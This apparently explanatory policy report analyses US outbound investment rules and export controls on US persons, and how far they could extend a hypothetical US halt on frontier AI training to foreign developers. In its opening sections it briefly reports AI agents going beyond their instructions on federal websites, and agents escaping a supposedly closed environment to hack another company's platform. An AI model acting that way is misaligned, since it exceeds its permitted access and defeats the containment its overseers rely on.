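# Outbound investment rules and controls on US persons: how far a US halt on frontier AI could reach foreign developers

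## Why a halt in one country can leak, and which laws follow people and money abroad

Two bodies of US law limit what Americans may do abroad with their money and skills. Under the Outbound Investment Security Program (the Treasury program), the Treasury Department bans some US investments in sensitive foreign technology and requires investors to report others. Under the Export Administration Regulations (the export rules), the Commerce Department restricts the help that Americans may give to foreign weapons work, military-intelligence services and makers of advanced chips, even when no American product changes hands. Officials wrote both with rival states in mind, above all China. Neither was written for a US halt on the most advanced AI work, but both would affect how much of that work Americans could continue abroad.

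Suppose Congress banned training AI models above a certain size on US soil. Training is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that turns data into a working model. Regulators usually measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations, called training compute, which is 10^25 or more for large recent models. Because the ban would cover only computation inside the United States, it would not stop people, money or companies from supporting the same work abroad. Under this law alone, a California investor with $200 million set aside for a laboratory whose main project had become illegal could put the money into a start-up in Paris instead. One of the laboratory's engineers, an Indian citizen on a US work visa, could accept a job in Abu Dhabi. The laboratory itself could try to finish the training run in Norway, where its British subsidiary rents computers.

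### What can leave

A *domestic halt* here means a binding stop that one country's government or courts impose on training AI models above some level of capability or compute. *Leakage* is when activity that a national rule has stopped at home moves abroad. The word comes from climate policy, where economists worry that a carbon tax in one country will push steelmaking, and its emissions, into another.

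Leakage from a US halt is the additional work that happens abroad because people, money or plans left the United States. It excludes work that would have happened anyway, such as a Chinese company training its next model with Chinese money and Chinese staff, which no rule about Americans covers. The additional work can be smaller than the outflow of people and money suggests. If a Californian invests $200 million in a Paris start-up that could have raised the same sum from a Gulf sovereign fund, the investment changes little except who owns the shares. The additional work can also be larger, if a well-known American shareholder attracts other investors.

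Money is the quickest thing to move abroad, and it usually brings other benefits with it. Treasury aimed its program at investments that "present a likelihood of conveying both capital and intangible benefits", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). The intangible benefits include managerial advice, standing, and introductions to staff and other lenders. For a foreign company with plenty of local capital, these may be worth more than the money.

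People take longer to move because they need a job and a visa, but an engineer can resign without anyone's permission, and her former employer cannot take back what she knows. Source code, notes on which training methods failed, and model weights (the billions of numbers that make up a finished model) can also be sent abroad over an ordinary network connection without anyone moving. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States, counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

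The fourth channel is a company's own operations. It is probably the most important, because a company can move its budget, staff and code to a foreign subsidiary in a single decision. Only a handful of firms have the resources to be frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, so a few boardroom decisions could largely determine how much work a halt pushes abroad.

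### No halt is in force

The United States has no domestic halt on frontier AI, and President Donald Trump does not want one. In late September 2026 he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). That same week he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, a much smaller step than agreeing to a halt.

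OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) went beyond their instructions on federal websites. It was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI resumed training about four weeks later, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This pause differed from a domestic halt because nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it, and OpenAI decided when it ended.

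Federal controls come closer to a halt but still fall short of one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration in effect already requires approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a developer may still train a model that it may not yet release. Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strictest, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would let the department's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or what goes into building them. The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the draft's other measures would wait 18 months. Powers like these could let an official order something close to a domestic halt, but none of the three proposals is law.

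The most direct attempt to obtain a halt is a lawsuit in state court. On 12 November 2026, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

The nonprofits seek the halt on a narrow legal ground, California's Unfair Competition Law, which plaintiffs more often use against misleading sales practices. They contend that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to public health and enjoyment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an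 incident of July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly closed environment and hacked another company's platform. Much of the rest of its opening quotes the defendants, including the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Private plaintiffs under this statute must also show a loss of their own. The nonprofits point to resources they had to divert from other work, a kind of loss that California's supreme court accepted in a 2023 case.

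Some states have asked for narrower orders that would apply only to OpenAI. Florida wants a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and its motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want it barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

If the nonprofits won, an injunction would bind the companies they sued, along with those companies' officers, employees and anyone who helped them evade it. It would not bind the investor in California, or the engineer once he had resigned. Both could move to a US company that was not sued. The defendants might find it harder to avoid the order by moving work abroad, because US courts have long held that a judge with authority over a company can order it to stop doing something in another country. It is much less clear whether a state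 law on unfair competition could support an order against a training run in Norway.

### Three ways to reach conduct abroad

A state that wants to govern what happens outside its borders needs some link to it. Three links matter here.

Territory is the simplest link. A government may regulate what anyone does inside the country, and the imagined ban on training runs rests entirely on territory. Its weakness, as the three characters have noticed, is that it ends at the border.

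A state may forbid its own citizens, and companies organised under its law, to do certain things anywhere in the world. The United States taxes its citizens abroad on this basis, and the Treasury program and the export rules on what Americans may do for foreigners rest on it too. Other governments generally tolerate this when the target really is American, but they object when Washington extends it to foreign companies because Americans own them. In 1982 the Reagan administration told the foreign subsidiaries of US companies to stop supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and several other European governments protested, some ordered firms on their soil to honour the contracts, and the administration dropped the measure within months.

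The export rules cover an American chip wherever it goes, including on resale from one foreign buyer to another. They also cover some foreign-made chips if the manufacturer used American technology or tools. The computers in Norway very probably contain such chips, so the US government could use these rules to hinder the British subsidiary's plan, whatever the nationality of the people involved.

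Chip controls already have a large literature. This report examines the second link, nationality, and how much it could add to a halt that would otherwise stop at the border.

### Who counts as a US person

Both regimes impose duties on a "US person", and they define the term almost identically. The Treasury Department's definition, *U.S. person* (2024), covers US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), entities organised under US law and their foreign branches, and any person in the United States. It is part of the regulations that have governed the department's program since 2 January 2025 (Part 850).

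The export rules cover all of these too. For the controls that matter here, they also cover what US immigration law calls "protected individuals", who include refugees and people granted asylum in the United States. A chip engineer might have US asylum but no green card, and his employer might send him to Singapore for six months. While there, he could buy a stake in a Chinese AI company without breaching the Treasury rule, because he is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident and is outside the United States. If he spent those six months helping to run an advanced chip plant in China, the export rules would still apply to him.

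| Who | Treasury program | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen living in London | US person | US person |
| Green-card holder working in Beijing | US person | US person |
| Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco | US person | US person |
| The same engineer after moving to Abu Dhabi | no | no |
| Engineer with US asylum, on a posting in Singapore | no | US person |
| London branch of a New York bank | US person | US person |
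| British subsidiary of a California company | no | no |

Differences this small will rarely decide a case. The rows where the two regimes agree matter more. Under both, a foreign citizen on a temporary visa, with neither a green card nor asylum, is a US person only while in the United States, so a rule about nationality also depends partly on location. The engineer with the offer from Abu Dhabi is a US person on the day he resigns but not once he has left the country. This is a sizeable gap for an industry that recruits worldwide.

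The British subsidiary is not a US person either, because it is organized under British law. The drafters of the Treasury program avoided a repeat of the 1982 quarrel by putting the duty on the American parent, which is responsible for certain investments by a foreign company it controls (a "controlled foreign entity"). The program also bars US persons from knowingly directing a foreign fund into a deal that would be illegal for a US person.

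### What the two regimes are for

The Treasury program began with Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed in August 2023 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict transactions in response to an emergency with a foreign source. In December 2025 Congress gave the program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which amends the Defense Production Act and lasts seven years. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which expressly authorises controls on the activities of US persons "wherever located".

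From 2016 onwards, some members of Congress wanted to screen American investment in China. According to the Congressional Research Service, when Congress overhauled the review of foreign investment in the United States in 2018, members weakened or dropped the proposals on outbound investment, partly under pressure from business. They tightened export controls instead. That left a gap, because export controls apply to technology and certain kinds of help, and an American fund could still finance a Chinese chip designer without shipping it anything. The 2023 executive order addressed that gap.

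The outbound investment program's stated target is the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. Under Part 850, the only such country is China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The COINS Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, none of which has a frontier developer. Treasury deliberately kept the program narrow to spare the wider economy, and Congress did not write it to slow down AI as such. An American may invest any amount in an AI company in Toronto or Tel Aviv if the company has no relevant ties to a country of concern.

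The export controls on people are older. BIS and its predecessors developed them from the early 1990s to keep Americans from helping foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons projects, even those that used no American goods. Later rules extended them to the military-intelligence services of certain countries and, from October 2022, to advanced chip production in China. In each case officials asked who would get the capability and what they might do to the United States with it.

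For someone who wants a halt because developers could lose control of frontier AI, a training run in Norway is as bad as one in Texas, even though Norway's government is friendly. Some American business groups that support the Treasury program's tailored approach have a milder version of this worry, that foreign firms will take over whatever business Americans give up in China. The COINS Act directs the executive branch to encourage other countries to adopt similar rules, which would help with the loss of business, but only for the countries on the list.

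France, Britain, Norway and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list. Under current rules, the Californian can send her $200 million to Paris without notifying Treasury, unless the start-up has relevant Chinese ties. Other US citizens can work on an ordinary commercial model in Norway without a BIS licence.

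## How the Treasury investment program works now

Part 850 sets out which Chinese ties would bring the Paris start-up under the Treasury program, and what the Californian would then have to do. Treasury wrote it to carry out President Biden's Executive Order 14105, which covers semiconductors, quantum information and AI. Biden asked Treasury to make investors report deals that might add to the threat described in the order, and to ban deals that posed a "particularly acute" one. An annex to the order lists the countries of concern. The president can change that list, according to U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the official notice of the final rule.

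Treasury took 15 months to work out the details. It received 60 letters on its first outline and more than 40 on the full draft, and many commenters wanted clear definitions and a narrow rule. The COINS Act calls for new regulations, but HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) reports that Treasury told investors to keep complying with Part 850 until those come out. The replacement that Treasury proposed in October 2026 would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

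No official approves deals in advance, and the Treasury program has no equivalent of the federal committee that can examine a foreign buyer's purchase of an American company. Investors must determine for themselves whether Part 850 bans a deal, requires a report or does not apply. Treasury does not publish a list of the companies the program covers, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

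In a hypothetical deal, a venture fund organised in Delaware and managed from San Francisco wants to pay $40 million for 8% of an AI company incorporated in Singapore. The company's two founders are Chinese citizens who live in Singapore and run the business from there. They own 30% and 25% of the shares.

### The investor

The Delaware fund is organised under US law, so it is a US person and the duties apply to it directly. Many American managers also run Cayman Islands funds for foreign clients. Such a fund is foreign, but it would still be a controlled foreign entity. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), the text of Part 850, treats a US person as the "parent" of a foreign entity if it holds more than half of the owners' votes or of the votes on the board. A general partner or a fund's investment adviser is also a parent. The San Francisco managers would therefore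 be responsible for the Cayman fund even if all its money came from Japan.

Control also passes down a chain of companies. Suppose a US company owns 60% of a Dutch company, which owns 55% of a firm in Malaysia. Because the US company controls the Dutch one, Treasury credits it with the whole 55%, rather than the 33% it would get by multiplying the two stakes, so the Malaysian firm is a controlled foreign entity too. If the US company owned only 45% of the Dutch company, Treasury would multiply the stakes, and the result (about 25%) would be too low to make the Malaysian firm a controlled foreign entity.

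A US parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign entity it controls from making an investment that would be illegal for a US person. It must also report the entity's notifiable deals. If a banned deal goes through anyway, officials will ask whether the parent had signed compliance agreements with the entity, trained its staff, audited its procedures and used the parent's voting rights in the entity.

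These duties cover only investments. The laboratory in the earlier example would have to try to stop its British subsidiary from buying a stake in a Beijing developer, but Part 850 would not require it to stop the subsidiary from training a model in Norway.

### The target

A covered foreign person is usually a "person of a country of concern" that engages in one of the listed technology activities. Companies based or incorporated in China, the Chinese government and the entities it controls are all persons of a country of concern. So is a company anywhere in the world if such persons together hold at least half of its equity, its votes or the votes on its board.

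The Singapore company meets that test because Chinese citizens own 55% of it. Treasury doesn't count Chinese citizens who are also US citizens or permanent residents. If the founder with 30% held a green card, the Chinese share would drop to 25%, and the company would no longer count as Chinese unless it had some other link. A company's board alone can also make it a person of a country of concern. Treasury gives the example of a company outside China with ten directors, six of them Chinese citizens without US residence.

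The program covers a Chinese company only if it does a listed activity, such as designing or making chips, building quantum computers or developing certain AI systems. Buying a listed product from someone else does not make a company covered.

Treasury's rules can also cover companies with no Chinese owners. A company becomes a covered foreign person if it has a stake or board seat in covered Chinese companies, or contractual control over them, and they account for more than half of any one of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. The Paris start-up could be wholly French-owned and still be covered if more than half its operating expenses went on a Beijing subsidiary that trains large models.

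Treasury adds together amounts from several Chinese companies, as long as each amount is at least $50,000 a year. In one Treasury example, a company holds 10% of each of two covered firms, which supply 30% and 21% of its net income. The total is 51%, so the company is covered. If the 30% were a share of capital spending instead, the company would not be covered, because Treasury does not add percentages of different measures together.

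The figures come from the latest audited annual accounts, where they exist. A young AI company's spending can multiply within a year, so its figures may be badly out of date by the time an investor reads them. The test has also left companies with Chinese subsidiaries or investments, from offshore holding companies to listed multinationals, unsure of their status, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026). The COINS Act does not mention the test.

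### The deal

Buying 8% of the Singapore company is an acquisition of equity, the most straightforward kind of covered transaction. Lending the $40 million as a convertible note would not avoid the rules, because the note would itself be a covered transaction. Converting it into shares would be another, which the fund would have to assess separately at that time.

A loan is a covered transaction only if it gives the lender something that shareholders usually have, such as an interest in profits or the right to appoint directors. A joint venture with a Chinese partner is covered wherever it operates, if the American partner knows that the venture will do listed work. New facilities are covered only if they are in China. Buying land or leasing a building there is covered if the American buyer or tenant plans for a Chinese company to do listed work on the site, even if it never does.

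The last kind of covered transaction is an investment in a foreign fund as a limited partner, meaning an investor who supplies capital but does not manage the fund. An American's stake becomes a covered transaction if she has reason to know that the fund will probably invest in Chinese AI, chip or quantum companies, and the fund later makes an investment that would be covered if an American made it.

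An investor cannot avoid the rules by investing through a shell company. The rules are harder to apply to a foreign company that has covered Chinese subsidiaries but does not meet the 50 percent test. Under Treasury's guidance, an American may generally buy that company's shares unless she knows, for instance from the prospectus, that the money is meant for those subsidiaries.

Part 850 does not cover contracts for technology licences, consulting or procurement unless the parties use them to evade it. An American laboratory could therefore sell advice to the Singapore company without reporting to Treasury, although the export rules might limit what it could share.

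### The AI tests

Treasury defines "AI system" so broadly that almost any machine-learning product qualifies, so which AI companies the program covers depends on its tests for end use and training compute. A single system that meets one of these tests is enough for a company to be covered.

| Result | What the AI system is for | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Designed exclusively for, or intended by the developer for, military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 using primarily biological sequence data |
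| Report to Treasury | Designed for any of those uses, if the ban does not already apply; or intended for cybersecurity applications, digital forensics tools, penetration testing tools or the control of robotic systems | More than 10^23 operations |

Military use includes weapons targeting, combat simulation and the design of weapons, among them chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Mass surveillance is covered whether or not the customer is a government. The two rows differ little for these uses, because a developer that builds a system partly for an army will nearly always intend the army to use it, and that intention is enough for a ban.

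Penetration testing means attacking a client's computers, with its consent, to find weak points. Biological sequence data is mostly strings of letters representing DNA and proteins. Models trained on it take far less computation to train than large language models, which is presumably why their threshold is ten times lower.

The notification threshold of 10^23 operations is low by present standards. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so a Chinese company that has trained a sizeable language model has likely exceeded the threshold. Treasury must periodically reassess both compute thresholds and can change them by public notice.

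Suppose the San Francisco fund wants shares in three Chinese developers, none of which intends its model for a listed end use. The first, in Beijing, trained its largest model with 5 × 10^22 operations, half the notice line, so the fund may invest any amount without filing. The second, the Singapore company, used 3 × 10^24 operations, which is 30 times the notice line but less than a third of the ban line, so the fund may invest if it tells Treasury afterwards. The third, also in Beijing, used 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the ban line, so the fund may not buy its shares in a private round.

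Small changes in the facts would alter these results. If the Singapore company had trained its model mainly on protein sequences, 3 × 10^24 operations would exceed the threshold for models trained on biological data, and the purchase would be illegal. If the first developer intended its small model to control warehouse robots, the fund would have to report that deal.

A reportable deal is also banned if the foreign company is on a US government blacklist. The best known is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. US persons could not invest in the Singapore company if it were on that list. They could still invest in the first developer even if it were on the list, because Part 850 bans investment in a blacklisted company only if the company does a listed activity, and the first developer does none.

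Treasury's guidance tells investors to count all the operations that went into a system. If a developer combines several pre-trained models, the investor adds their totals. If it uses distillation, which trains a small model on what a larger one has learned, the larger model's training counts too. So if the first developer had distilled its model from one that took 2 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 2.005 × 10^25, and a deal that would otherwise need no report would be illegal. The developer may not know how much computation the larger model took, particularly if a competitor built it and never published the figure.

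"Developing" an AI system also includes making substantive changes to someone else's, such as removing its safeguards. A start-up that modifies a large open model for sale could therefore cross the threshold for banned investment even if it has only a few chips of its own. Treasury exempts companies that fine-tune a model strictly for internal, non-commercial use, unless that use is military, surveillance or one of a few others on its lists.

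An AI developer can also fall under a ban that Treasury wrote for hardware. Americans may not invest in a covered company that develops, installs, sells or produces a supercomputer of at least 100 double-precision or 200 single-precision petaflops, built from advanced chips and housed within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that speed on paper. The ban could therefore cover a developer that installs such a cluster, even if it trains its models with fewer than 10^25 operations. It probably would not cover a developer that rents computing from a cloud company, since buying a service does not by itself count as a listed activity.

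All of these tests apply only after an investor has established the Chinese link, however large the model.

### What the investor has to find out

The fund breaks the rule only if it knew the relevant facts when the deal closed. Knowledge here covers actual knowledge, awareness that a fact is highly probable, and "reason to know", which means that the fund would have learned the fact through a reasonable and diligent inquiry. A fund that made no inquiry can therefore still be liable.

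For the Singapore company, the fund would have to ask who owns the shares, how much computation each model took and who the customers are. It should compare the answers with public information and commercial databases, and try to get the company to confirm them in the contract. That confirmation helps, but Treasury does not treat it as enough on its own, and evasive replies count as a warning sign. If the fund does all this properly, it has not broken the rule even if the company hid a larger model.

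The date matters more for AI than for most industries because investors are often paying for the next model. The first Beijing developer is below every threshold today. If it tells the fund that the money will pay for a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, the fund is aware of a high probability that the company will cross the threshold for a ban, and Treasury would treat the purchase as prohibited from the start. If the company instead decides on such a run a year after the purchase, having given no earlier hint of it, the purchase stays legal, and the fund does not have to sell its shares or monitor the company's training. Buying more shares at that point would be a new transaction, assessed separately.

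An investor that later gains actual knowledge of something it missed must report it within 30 days, even if the deal would have been illegal. Officials can still conclude after the report that the investor knew at the time of the deal.

### Americans at foreign funds

An American who works for a foreign investor could do much of what Part 850 forbids without spending her own money. The ban on "knowingly directing" a foreign fund's deals is meant to prevent this. It applies to people with the authority to make investment decisions or take a substantial part in them, such as officers, directors and members of an investment committee.

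An American citizen on the investment committee of a fund in Abu Dhabi may not vote for the fund to buy shares in the developer with the 4 × 10^25 model. She can avoid liability by recusing herself, which means staying out of the decision (including any recommendation), the transaction documents and the negotiations with the developer. If she has already begun negotiating when she learns about the model, she must stop at once. The fund can then buy the shares without her judgement or contacts, and the developer still gets the money.

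An American accountant at the same fund may check the developer's books on her managers' instructions because she has no authority over the decision. A lawyer without such authority may also advise on the deal. A foreign committee member would be subject to the ban while visiting New York.

The ban on directing does not cover notifiable deals, so the American could vote for a notifiable investment in the Singapore company without having to report it. The COINS Act extends the reporting duty to people who direct such deals, as Cleary Gottlieb points out, but only once Treasury's new regulations are in force.

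Part 850 does not stop an American from working for a covered company. For example, an American at an Abu Dhabi fund could resign and join a covered Beijing developer without any duty to Treasury.

### The exceptions

The broadest exception is for listed shares. Americans may buy publicly traded securities on any exchange, in any currency, whatever the company does. The San Francisco fund cannot invest in the developer with the 4 × 10^25 model while it is private, but it can buy the developer's shares on the market once it lists in Hong Kong. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2024), which officials extended in May 2025, adds that American depositary receipts, the certificates through which foreign shares trade in the United States, also qualify.

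In December 2025, Treasury confirmed that the exception for publicly traded securities can cover newly issued shares as well as shares bought from other shareholders. Only purchases of new shares put money into the company. Before a company goes public, an American may agree to buy its shares, as long as they are trading by the time she acquires them, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026). She may also buy new shares that a listed company issues later, if they are interchangeable with the existing ones. The exception therefore lets American capital reach Chinese AI developers, but without the influence and personal help that come with a large private stake.

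For the same reason, the exception does not cover a buyer who gets more than the usual protections of a minority shareholder. Treasury at first treated the right to nominate a director as exceeding those protections. But Chinese law gives this right to anyone with 1% of a company, and Hong Kong law to anyone with 2.5%, so an investor could lose the exception just by buying more shares. The December guidance allows nomination rights that all similar shareholders have, but a right to appoint a director still disqualifies the purchase.

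Index funds, mutual funds and other funds registered with the US securities regulator are exempt on similar grounds. A limited partner in a private fund is exempt if she has committed no more than $2 million to it, or if her contract bars the fund from using her money for a deal that Part 850 would ban or make reportable. The limited partner exception matters mainly for stakes in foreign funds, because an American fund must obey the rule itself.

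An American company can fund a Chinese subsidiary that it controls if the money supports work that is not on Treasury's lists or maintains listed work that the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025. For example, a US software company whose Shanghai office was training models with 10^24 operations in 2024 could keep financing that work. If the office began a project of 4 × 10^25 operations in 2026, the company would have trouble describing it as maintenance.

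The program also exempts payments on commitments that investors made to funds before the rules took effect. A pension plan that promised $50 million to a private fund in 2023 can pay when the fund calls for the money, even if the fund then buys into a Chinese developer. The exemption doesn't cover commitments to invest in a particular company. Part 850 applied to a share purchase if the buyer signed the contract in December 2024 and the deal closed the following February.

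Employees of a covered company may accept shares or stock options as pay, and may exercise the options. Americans may also work there, so an American researcher could join the Beijing developer and become a part owner, even though an American fund could not buy shares from it. Treasury designed the program to regulate investors, and leaves the work people do for these companies to the export rules.

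One exception applies when Americans buy out Chinese owners. If a US buyer acquired the two founders' entire 55% stake in the Singapore company, and no other Chinese link remained, the purchase would be exempt because the company would no longer be covered. Treasury can also exempt deals involving countries with similar controls on their own outbound investment.

### Asking for an exemption and filing a notice

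An investor whose deal fits none of the exceptions can ask the Treasury Secretary to exempt it in the national interest. The Secretary consults other departments and weighs factors such as American supply chains, defence production and US technological leadership. Treasury asks investors to send a letter with supporting documents as far ahead of the deal as possible, and an exemption is valid only in writing. The department may attach binding conditions. It has said it expects to grant exemptions "only in exceptional circumstances".

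The Singapore deal is only notifiable, so the fund does not need permission. It has 30 days from completion to file a notice online, and a senior officer must certify that the notice is accurate. The fund must state the price, its stake and any board seats, the commercial reason for the deal, the company's listed activity, and the known users of its products. It must keep the supporting papers, including pitch decks, for ten years. Every American investor in the same round files separately.

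The fund should expect an acknowledgement and possibly questions from officials. By then the company already has the $40 million. In about 21 months, Treasury received roughly 100 notices on chips and AI together, from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That count excludes purchases of listed shares and other excepted transactions, which don't have to be reported.

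## The proposed ban on investing in any Chinese AI developer

On 22 October 2026, Treasury proposed replacing Part 850 with a new Part 851, which would ban American investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's size or purpose. The San Francisco fund only had to notify Treasury when it paid $40 million for 8% of the Singapore company. Under the proposed rules, the same purchase would be illegal. So would a stake in the first Beijing developer, whose model is so small that the fund can now invest without filing anything.

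None of this is law yet. Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026, and Part 850 governs every deal until a final rule replaces it. The law firm Wiley writes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) that the new rules would not be retroactive, so the fund could keep the shares it already owns.

### What Congress changed

Part 850 rests on emergency powers that President Biden invoked in 2023, so a later president could have ended the program without Congress. The COINS Act of 18 December 2025, passed as part of the annual defence bill, largely prevents that for the seven years it lasts. The law firm Steptoe describes the act's main purpose as giving the program "a discrete statutory basis", while leaving the executive branch wide latitude over the regulations.

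The Act names five sectors. Chips, quantum technology and AI were already in the program, and Congress added supercomputing and hypersonic systems. Treasury can add others after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment, and it has used that power to propose adding biotechnology. The Act also authorises the Treasury Secretary to set the technical parameters that separate a banned technology from a reportable one, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). So although Congress told Treasury to regulate AI investment, the flat ban on AI is Treasury's own choice.

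Investors also get some help that Part 850 did not offer. Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded* lists a process for asking Treasury whether a planned deal would be illegal and a public database of covered companies. The answers will not bind Treasury, and the database will be incomplete, so a fund that finds no entry for the Singapore company would still have to investigate its owners. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, Congress exempted authorised intelligence activities altogether.

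The Act gives Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue final regulations. That leaves a little over three months after comments close, and Treasury took 15 months over the first version. The final rule will set its own starting date. The Act requires Treasury to give investors "a reasonable timeframe for compliance" (Covington, 2025), so even a rule published on the last permitted day might not apply immediately. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told the Associated Press that the proposal was "just the first step in a fairly long process" (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

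### Five countries, and the missing sixth

The Act lists six countries of concern, but the proposal treats only five as current: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that the Act covers the sixth, Venezuela, only as long as it remains under the Maduro regime.

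US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions* (Shalal, 2026) reports that Treasury's position is now that his government "no longer exists" and that its successor, led by his former deputy Delcy Rodríguez, does not meet the definition. The draft still keeps the Act's wording. According to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026), Treasury's fact sheet still names Venezuela under Maduro but says that the country does not qualify today. Treasury added that the rule could reach some investments in Venezuelan companies anyway, without saying which. An investment in a Venezuelan company with Chinese or Russian owners would be an obvious candidate.

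The longer list makes little practical difference to AI because, as Cleary Gottlieb points out, sanctions already bar Americans from investing in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. China is still the main country affected. Russia could become an exception. Wiseman and Tang note that Treasury published the proposal days after President Trump waived sanctions on Russia following a diesel deal with Vladimir Putin. If Washington also lifted the sanctions on investment, the Treasury program would be the main remaining barrier to American money in Russian AI companies.

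### Any "SI system"

Treasury's draft uses the term "super intelligence systems", or SI systems, instead of "AI systems", because an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 renamed AI "super intelligence". The new name does not imply unusual ability, so even a warehouse robot can be an SI system.

The research firm Rhodium Group gives the fullest account of the definition in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), whose title refers to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It interprets "SI system" to include anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Part 850 listed "the control of robotic systems" as a reportable use but never defined the phrase, so investors had to decide for themselves whether a self-driving car was a robotic system. Part 851 would settle that question, and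 investments that qualified would be banned instead of reportable.

Part 850 defined AI systems broadly but limited the program's scope with tests for end use and training compute. Part 851 drops those tests, so the definition alone determines which technology is covered. The ban on American private investment would apply equally to a Chinese carmaker that writes its own driving software and a laboratory training the country's largest language model.

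The ban would apply to companies that *develop* SI systems, so it would not cover a Shanghai restaurant chain that buys a chatbot from a supplier. If Treasury keeps its present view that substantive changes to someone else's model count as development, a six-person software firm that adapts an open model for sale would be a developer.

The ban would work much like the existing rules on quantum technology, since Part 850 already bans nearly all covered quantum deals, as WilmerHale notes. But the quantum industry is small and specialised, while AI is becoming part of most software. Banning investment in every Chinese AI developer would therefore come closer to banning private investment in Chinese technology generally.

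### Who counts as Chinese

Because the proposal would leave no test of size or purpose for AI, a company's link to China would matter more. Treasury also proposes to widen the range of links that qualify.

Under Part 850, the Singapore company falls outside the program if the founder with 30% has a green card, because Chinese persons then own too little of it. Part 851 would also cover the company if it is under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person. Rhodium Group reports that a person has such control if they can direct the company's management "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". If the founder with 25% has an agreement that lets him choose the chief executive, the company would again count as Chinese.

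The words "or otherwise" could make the ban much broader. A French company with French shareholders might have a Chinese citizen as its chief executive, and a chief executive directs management. Treasury may not intend to cover that company, but an investor's lawyer would want to see the final text before concluding that it isn't covered.

The second change expands the definition of a company's principal place of business, which under Part 850 is broadly the place from which its managers run it. The proposal adds the place where its main business activities happen, wherever its formal headquarters may be. A company could no longer escape the program by moving its executives to Singapore while its engineers stayed in Beijing. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably wants to avoid a repeat of its trouble with Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and took money from the American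 venture firm Benchmark. The change would also cover many Chinese biotechnology companies registered in the Cayman Islands.

A founder who wants American money would have to move both the work and control of the company out of China. That is much more expensive than changing a registered address, but it is possible.

### Americans at foreign firms, and the Pentagon's list

An American on the investment committee of an Abu Dhabi fund must now recuse herself from banned deals, but she can vote for reportable ones without notifying the US Treasury. The proposal would ban every private investment in a Chinese AI developer, so she would have to recuse herself from all such deals, where today she need only avoid those involving large models or certain uses. It would also require US executives at foreign companies to notify Treasury personally of any reportable deal they "knowingly" direct. She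 could still take part in reportable deals in other sectors, but she would have to disclose her foreign employer's deals to the US government.

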